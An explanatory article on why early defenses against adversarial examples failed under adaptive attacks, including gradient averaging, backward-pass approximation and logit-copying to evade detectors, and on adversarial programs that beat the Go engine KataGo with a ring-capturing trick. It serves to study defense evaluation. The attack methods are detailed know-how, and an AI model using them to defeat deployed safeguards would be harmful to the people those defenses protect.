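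The remaining defense with shattered gradients was a detector. Ma and colleagues used a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on an input's distances to its nearest neighbors in a set of clean pictures. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade because their own adaptive attack never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attributes that attack's failure to the way it searched. As the picture changes, so do its nearest neighbors, and a gradient computed from the current ones points the wrong way.

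Athalye and colleagues needed none of the new techniques here. They attacked the plain classifier, ignoring the detector, until the network was very confident in the wrong answer. The detector classified 97% of the resulting pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

### Stochastic gradients

Other defenders added randomness. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each picture to a random size and surrounded it with a random border of black pixels before classifying it, which gave 12,528 possible patterns per picture. The gradient an attacker computes for one pattern may not apply to the next.

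The defense did well against attackers who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled one undefended network on every picture, but with random resizing the same network got 96.9% of those pictures right. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the resizing and designed each picture to fool the network under a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The best of these attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but Xie and colleagues dismissed that attack as "computationally impossible" and doubted that the search would converge.

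The attacker does not need to try every pattern, for much the same reason that a pollster does not need to ask every voter. The aim is a picture that fools the network on average over the patterns $t$, and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

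At each step the attacker draws $k$ new patterns, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction. Xie and colleagues' own attack had gone wrong by tailoring the picture to a fixed few patterns, and drawing new ones at each step prevents this. The averaging attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on a picture as a success only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

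Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique, Expectation over Transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, originally to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle. Most adversarial pictures stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The researchers averaged over random poses, distances and lighting to design a surface pattern, then 3D-printed a turtle with it. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only 2. Random resizing changes an image less than moving the camera around an object does.

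In their study of the ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues also objected to counting an attack's running time as protection. A defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second.

#### A correct verdict from a faulty test

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons and tends to keep the most active ones. They tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reported that the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

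That figure came from a mistake, which Dhillon and Carlini explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original defense averages its answer over many random passes through the network, but Carlini left out the averaging when rebuilding it. This made the rebuilt network less accurate on ordinary pictures, so Carlini doubled the number of neurons the defense samples to compensate. As a result, the defense switched off fewer neurons and was weaker.

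Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong answer less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network did so 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used the real defense for the forward pass and the undefended network for the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The 2018 conclusion was correct, but the evidence published for it contained a mistake that stood for more than two years. Before publishing, Athalye and colleagues had reproduced the inventors' original results and shared their own with the inventors, but neither step caught the mistake. Dhillon and Carlini said that they would not have found it if both groups had not released their code. They also warned that the backward-pass approximation does not suit every case, since a carelessly chosen approximation often makes an attack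 less effective than using the true gradient.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses run a long computation on the picture before classifying it. To get a gradient through this computation, the attacker multiplies the slopes of all its steps. If a hundred steps each have a slope of 0.8, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, too small to be useful. If each slope is 1.2, the product is about 80 million.

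PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model of ordinary images to replace each input with a similar but more probable image. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack through the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by running PixelDefend normally on the forward pass and treating its slope as 1 on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 9%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing.

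Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, works similarly on handwritten digits. The defender trains a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify a picture, the system searches for the $z$ whose generated picture is closest to it, then classifies $G(z)$ instead.

For defenses like this, Athalye and colleagues proposed a change of variables. Instead of altering the pixels, the attacker alters $z$:

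$$\text{minimize}\quad \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

This is the search that Carlini and Wagner had used against detectors, with $G(z)$ in place of the altered picture. The attacker has to compute a gradient through the generator only once, so the gradient does not vanish. The result is a picture the generator can produce, so a perfect cleaning step would leave it unchanged. The search always found an adversarial example, with about 1.5 times the distortion needed to fool an undefended network.

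The change of variables produced pictures that fooled only an idealized version of Defense-GAN. The real defense searches imperfectly for the closest generated picture, and it often replaced an adversarial picture with a different one. Athalye and colleagues returned to the backward-pass approximation, which succeeded 45% of the time. The largest changes in those successes correspond to a distortion of about 4 on the scale Carlini and Wagner used for digits, just past the point where they judged changes to become noticeable. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness thus comes from its imprecise search, and improving the search might weaken the defense.

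### The results, defense by defense

The table gives each defense's accuracy under the strongest attack in the study. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 allows a change of about 8 levels out of 256. The $\ell_2$ budgets are averaged over the pixels. Where the inventors also proposed a version with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense without it.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
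|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman and colleagues) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input cleaning (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered, in part stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0%; corrected in 2020 to 0.1% |
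| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song and colleagues) | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

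Only the five CIFAR-10 rows with a budget of 0.031 are directly comparable. Defense-GAN's 55% against adversarial training's 47% doesn't show that it is the stronger defense, because digits are much easier to defend than color photographs and the two budgets measure different things. Any wrong label counted on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, picked at random, because mistaking one breed of dog for another means little.

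The 5% for Ma and colleagues' detector is probably too high. An appendix to the study reports 2% at half the attack budget, and a larger budget can't make a model more robust.

Adversarial training and its cascade variant were the two defenses whose claims held up. The cascade variant, by Na and colleagues, generates some of its training attacks on an earlier network, which takes less computation. Na and colleagues reported only about 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where Madry and colleagues' adversarial training keeps more than 70%. Athalye and colleagues attributed this modest claim to Na and colleagues having tested their own defense with a strong attack. Where the study gives figures for adding a broken defense to adversarial training, PixelDefend made no difference and thermometer encoding made the result worse.

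### Warning signs of a faulty test

An evaluator who sees high robust accuracy needs some way to tell a robust model from a failed search. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if the search is working:

- A single gradient step does better than many. The repeated search can do everything the single step can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker could have run it too. Buckman and colleagues' own tests contained this sign, since pictures made for a different network cut accuracy to 67% when their white-box attack left about 80%.
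- An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time. No classifier can withstand an attacker who may replace the whole picture. Samangouei and colleagues ran an unlimited attack on Defense-GAN that fooled their weakest model only 30% of the time.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search doesn't. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error, a search that missed it wasn't following a useful gradient.
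- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every picture allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, and a much larger budget should let in many more errors.

All five describe the attack. They can show that a robustness figure is too high, but not what the true figure is. To find the true figure, the evaluator has to repair the search. Athalye and colleagues wanted every defense paper to include an attempt at an adaptive attack designed after the defense was final. If the defenders then change the defense, they need a new attack for the new version. In a second talk, they argued that the purpose of an evaluation is to try and fail to show that the defense is wrong.

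They also cautioned that their list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed why this was a mistake in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They examined a defense that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, for which its inventors had reported none of the five signs. In one setup on 100 ImageNet categories, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under projected gradient descent from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without noise. Under the averaged attack, the noise reduced accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, perturbation limit and type of noise that they tried. They recommended adding such an attack to the checklist, but warned that the longer list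 might still miss some cases.

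## Thirteen defenses already tested against tailored attacks, 2020

By 2020, nearly every new defense against adversarial examples came with an adaptive attack designed by its own inventors, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those attacks were strong enough by attacking thirteen recent defenses themselves. They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in several cases to zero.

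Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, so each had already passed peer review. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept one. They reported on every defense they picked, so the thirteen weren't selected because the attacks succeeded. But the thirteen are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all defenses would fail. All claimed white-box robustness, and the inventors shared their code. Twelve of the thirteen groups of inventors replied and confirmed the results.

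"Nearly every" slightly overstates how many of these thirteen papers included an adaptive evaluation, since Tramèr and colleagues describe four as having none. The other nine are better evidence of what goes wrong when researchers try to attack their own defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses, whereas Athalye and colleagues had needed them for some defenses in 2018. Tramèr's group therefore called the problem "methodological rather than technical". The defenses' inventors could have used the same tools, but they chose the wrong ones or used them badly. The group suspected that earlier studies were partly to blame because they had published only the attack that finally worked, so it also wrote up its own first guesses and failed attempts.

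### Hiding the gradient on purpose

Many neural networks use a rule called ReLU, in which each neuron passes on its value if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced this rule with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer produces the values 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.51, so the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. If that layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −2, their combined contribution jumps from 1.5 to −1.02. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect this jump, because the third value is set to zero there.

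Xiao and colleagues knew of the 2018 study and believed that its findings did not apply to their defense. They proved that in a wide layer even a small change to the image almost always changes which neurons win. Training still works because the winners rarely change when the weights change and the image stays the same. They knew of no smooth approximation of the activation that an attacker could use on the backward pass, and they expected the errors of any approximation to accumulate from layer to layer.

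They tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8 brightness levels out of 256. An adversarially trained network with the new rule kept 50.7% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 13.1% with the new rule and 0% with ReLU.

Xiao and colleagues' white-box attacks all followed the gradient, which they had designed the network to ruin. Their black-box attacks only transferred images made to attack other networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can also query the network.

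Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, where the original tests had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%, so each gradient was valid only on its own stretch. To estimate the average slope over a wider area, they used 20,000 small random changes to the picture at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The new rule had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives.

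### A detector that adds noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed detecting adversarial pictures by adding random noise to them. They had noticed that noise tends to move the logits of an adversarial picture back toward the true label, while it moves those of an ordinary picture in no particular direction. For the predicted label $y$ and every other label $i$, their detector computes

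$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\big(z(x)_y-z(x)_i\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y-z(x+\delta)_i\big]$$

where $z$ gives the logits and $\delta$ is the noise. The formula subtracts the predicted label's average lead with noise from its lead without noise. If the predicted label loses too much of its lead over any other label, the detector rejects the picture.

Suppose the threshold is 3. Noise cuts an ordinary picture's lead from 10 to 9, so the picture scores 1 and passes. Projected gradient descent makes the network as confident in the wrong label as the budget allows. If noise cuts that label's lead from 40 to 25, the picture scores 15. Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change stops just after the answer flips. The wrong label might lead by 0.1 without noise and trail by 5 with it, for a score of 5.1. Both scores are above 3, so the detector rejects both adversarial pictures.

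On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 99.1% of images made with projected gradient descent and rejected 0.2% of ordinary ones. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise. They borrowed the method Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 against the dropout detector, and averaged the attack's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the resulting images.

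The borrowed attack addressed only half of the formula. Averaging over noise produces a wrong answer that persists under noise, but the search still makes the network far too confident, so a lead of 40 that falls only to 34 under noise still scores 6.

To get past the detector, the picture needs an ordinary lead that also holds up under noise. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying. They picked a clean picture $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered picture with the same logits:

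$$\text{minimize}\quad \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack, which copies the average logits of a class. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught at most 2.2% of theirs. They then trained a new detector on pictures from their attack, and it caught 62.7% of such pictures. The new detector caught 1.7% when they designed an attack against it. They also repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining many times, and the final detector caught 2.9%.

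### Deleting pixels and rebuilding the picture

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes random pixels from a picture, estimates the complete picture from those that remain, and passes the result to a classifier trained on such rebuilt pictures. The missing pixels can be estimated because photographs are repetitive. Statisticians use the same method to predict customers' film ratings from an incomplete table. Yang and colleagues expected the deletions to break up the adversarial pattern and the rebuilding to restore the large shapes that people recognize.

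Because attackers had beaten earlier cleaning steps with the backward-pass approximation, the ME-Net paper ran that attack for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy, while three older cleaning defenses kept 9% or less. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was 41.5% under one and 64.9% under the other, and the researchers took this as further evidence of robustness. But both attacks reduced accuracy less than the general attack they were meant to improve on, so the results show only that Yang and colleagues had not yet found a good adaptive attack.

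The backward-pass approximation works around a step that has no useful gradient. ME-Net is also hard to attack because it deletes different pixels every time it runs. Yang and colleagues restarted their attack several times, but restarting doesn't help if each step still follows the gradient from a single random deletion.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original attack on a version of ME-Net that uses a faster rebuilding method. Accuracy was 35%, or 50% with adversarial training. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%, respectively. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. With the slower rebuilding method behind Yang and colleagues' best results, accuracy without adversarial training was 13%. They did not attack the slower method with adversarial training, which had scored 52.8%, because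 training it would have taken about ten years of processor time.

### Errors that recurred

Roth's group and Yang's group each made the mistake of testing its defense with an attack that had beaten an older defense and was designed to get around that defense's obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake to be common, and their paper asks researchers not to use its thirteen attacks as templates.

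Other inventors attacked only part of their defense. One group's defense compressed each picture and rebuilt it before classifying it. The group made adversarial pictures against the classifier alone and showed that compression undid most of the damage. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels on a handwritten digit, about the same as for an undefended network.

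Attacking every part of a defense at once can also fail. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed a detector that rejects a picture if noise changes the network's answer, or if moving the picture to another label takes too many steps, a sign of excessive confidence. The paper's own attack used a sum of four loss terms, which pulled the search in different directions. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that the network got wrong with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back toward the original until it passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

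Some inventors stopped their attacks too early. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks to agree on the right label but spread the rest of their probability over different wrong ones, so that an image that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. On CIFAR-10, they reported 48.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent when each pixel could change by at most 0.01. The attack started at a random point and took ten steps of 0.001, so a pixel that began at one edge of its allowed range could get only halfway to the other edge.

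Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three random starts. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different attack, which begins with a badly altered picture and moves back toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the added attack reduced it to 0%.

They summed up their advice in six themes. An attacker should:

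- attack the whole defense, or something close to it;
- find the parts that matter most and target those;
- choose an objective that makes the search easier, such as copying a clean picture's logits;
- make sure that the loss function is consistent;
- try different search methods, with enough steps and repetitions;
- use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training, if the defense includes it.

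The first two can conflict, and the attacker has to study the defense to decide between them. Tramèr and colleagues recommended simple attacks above all, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed. In every case their attack was simpler than the adaptive attack the defense's inventors had used.

### Loss functions that reward the wrong picture

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2016 that some loss functions are hard to search. Better search doesn't fix an inconsistent loss function, because even the input with the highest loss might not fool the defense.

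The clearest example comes from a defense called asymmetrical adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to survive. The defender trains one detector per label. In one version, the system answers with the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if even that score is below a threshold. Its inventors' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong labels:

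$$L(x')=\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

Here $h_i$ is the detector's score for label $i$, and $y$ is the true label. Suppose the picture shows a cat, there are three labels and the threshold is 2.

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Frog | Inventors' loss | Dog's lead | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | Cat |
| Altered picture A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | Cat |
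| Altered picture B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Dog |

Picture A raises every score by 3, so the system still answers "cat". Picture B fools the system, but the inventors' loss is lower for B than for A. A search that maximizes this loss would therefore choose A and use up its budget without fooling the system.

Tramèr and colleagues picked a target label $t$ and maximized its lead instead:

$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} h_i(x')$$

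In the table, this loss is −2 for A and 1 for B. Once the target label was ahead, they raised its score further to clear the threshold. They repeated the search for each of the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures. The same change lowered the accuracy of a second version, which adds a separate classifier, from 30% to 11%.

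An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. The EMPIR defense classifies by a majority vote of three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues knowingly attacked the average of the networks' probabilities instead of the vote. If two networks give the wrong label a probability of 0.55 and the third gives it 0, the wrong label wins the vote although its average probability is only 0.37. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%. An inconsistent loss does the most harm when the attack fails, because the evaluator can't tell whether the defense worked or the loss led the search in the wrong direction.

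### Whether one attack could do for every defense

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can fully evaluate every defense, and that people have to design each adaptive attack by hand. They argued, in what they called an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding an undefended network's logits very finely would stop a plain gradient attack, but not an attacker who estimated slopes from slightly larger changes to the input.

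"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" compared its results with those of AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, which other researchers had run on four of the same defenses. On two of the four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks broke the defense completely. AutoAttack also could not be applied directly to many of the other defenses, such as the detectors.

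In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), one reviewer agreed with the general claim but asked how many of the thirteen defenses had really needed a tailored attack. Pang's three networks lost most of their accuracy to longer runs of a standard attack, which a tool could do. The no-free-lunch argument also rules out less than the paper's conclusion suggests. It shows that no fixed attack works on every defense, but a program might still be able to study each defense and design an attack for it, and researchers later began trying to build one.

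Another reviewer, a security researcher, considered the term "white-box" insufficient and wanted a precise statement of what each attacker could see, such as training data, gradients, scores or only labels.

### What survived the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests had overstated robustness, not to bring every accuracy to zero. The table lists the defenses for which they gave CIFAR-10 figures under both an earlier attack and their own. The attack budget was about 8 levels for all but Pang's three networks. For the noise detector, the figures are the shares of attacks caught.

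| Defense | Earlier attack | New attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% | Slope averaged over nearby pictures |
| Noise detector (Roth and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0% | Copied a clean picture's logits |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Gradient averaged over 40 deletions |
| Ensemble diversity (Pang and colleagues) | 48.4% | 0% | More and larger steps, and a second attack |
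| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed steps that caused rounding errors |
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 24% | Under 0.5% | Targeted the distances that decide the answer |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Ran the gradient through the random mixing |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Consistent loss |

Mixup inference blends each picture with random others before classifying it. Most of its 43.9% accuracy under attack comes from the underlying network, which keeps 42.5% without the blending. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% because the attack took a lot of computation, and thought more steps would probably lower the figure. They had more confidence in the 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training, because doubling the steps and adding random starts changed it by only about one point. The 37% is lower than the figure for standard adversarial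 training.

They also did not claim that the ideas behind these defenses have no merit. When they attacked ME-Net's classifier alone, without the deletion and rebuilding, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although its training had included no adversarial pictures. Training on damaged and rebuilt pictures seems to have made the network itself slightly more robust, as Yang and colleagues had hoped. Tramèr and colleagues also left open how well Roth's noise detector would work on top of an adversarially trained network. Their attack on the detector copies a clean picture's logits, which is hard to do on such networks, so it would probably fail there.

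## A Go program patched against its losing positions

Researchers who attacked image defenses usually broke each one only once, so their work didn't show whether a defender who keeps patching holes eventually fixes them all. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, is a better test. In 2022 researchers trained other programs to beat it, and that December its developer, David Wu, began retraining it on the kinds of positions it had been losing.

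Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Winning without playing well

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Its depth is measured in visits, and the more visits KataGo makes before each move, the better it plays. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor.

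Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, mounted an adaptive attack on KataGo by training programs they called adversaries to beat a frozen copy of it. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.

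The first adversary took 20 processor-days to train, 0.13% as many as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when nothing is left to gain, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

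Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. This was a patch in the ordinary software sense, because one explicit rule covered every possible position. They also trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it never won by the passing trick.

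The second adversary won in another way. Training it took 2,223 processor-days, 14% of the time used to train KataGo. It beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It beat the patched version in 95.7% of games. Even at ten million visits, where each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

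*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, has example games of this cyclic attack, which runs as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move.

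The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied its games and used the same trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have used the trick against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

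### Three repairs

Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began with the cyclic attack already under way. The old adversary did steadily worse against the new networks, and it lost all 50 games against one released in May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though it set them up a little differently. Each additional win had taken more computation than before, so they thought that retraining KataGo much more might make exploiting it require too much computation to be practical.

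Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They had good reasons to expect success. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, and people who know the cyclic attack can easily teach beginners to defend against it. Image classifiers tend to lose some ordinary accuracy when they become more robust, but Go has no such trade-off, since a program that handles rings correctly is a better player.

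Go has no perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues defined robustness differently. They wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a person would avoid, and that an attacker cannot beat without using a great deal of computing power. More tentatively, they also wanted the program to be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

Wu made the first repair by starting a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games from special positions, including some that online players had found. Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Both networks held up against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them.

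One new adversary, which didn't rely on rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason in a position where it could normally take one back. The superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, blocked the recapture, and the adversary revived a group that had been effectively dead. This "gift attack" took 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which captured larger, longer rings and won more than half its games against the May 2024 network.

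For the second repair, they alternated between defense and attack for nine rounds. In each round they first retrained KataGo until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Every retrained version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had practiced on, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary's play was weak and repetitive.

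The ninth adversary beat the ninth and final KataGo in 90% of games. When KataGo searched more deeply, at 65,536 visits per move, it still lost 42%. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played against the eight intermediate versions, just as a real attacker would not have. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the program's training compute.

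All these adversaries captured rings. They differed in the size and location of the ring and in the shape of the small group inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every variant about equally easy to defend against.

The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighboring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer.

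The table shows how the new adversaries did against each repaired program.

| Repair | Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions | KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final version | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
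| Nine rounds | Final version | Cyclic, ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network did better against the cyclic adversary when it searched longer. At 65,536 visits, it lost 27% of its games (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, *Beyond the Board*, 2024).

After ruling out convolution as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. A program that plays only against equally strong copies of itself gains little from exploring odd positions. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would fix the problem.

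### KataGo and its rivals since 2024

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They built a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers and had it play from 24 openings taken from games between KataGo and the 2023 adversary, each with a ring already on the board. In 720 games, the adversary's success rate was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The evaluation was static, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against their own network.

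*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such tests. It tested six defenses for other programs that learn by trial and error against 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defense overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An attacker that does badly against a new defense may therefore only have the wrong settings for it.

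KataGo itself now has transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often. The claim concerns ordinary strength and does not cover rings.

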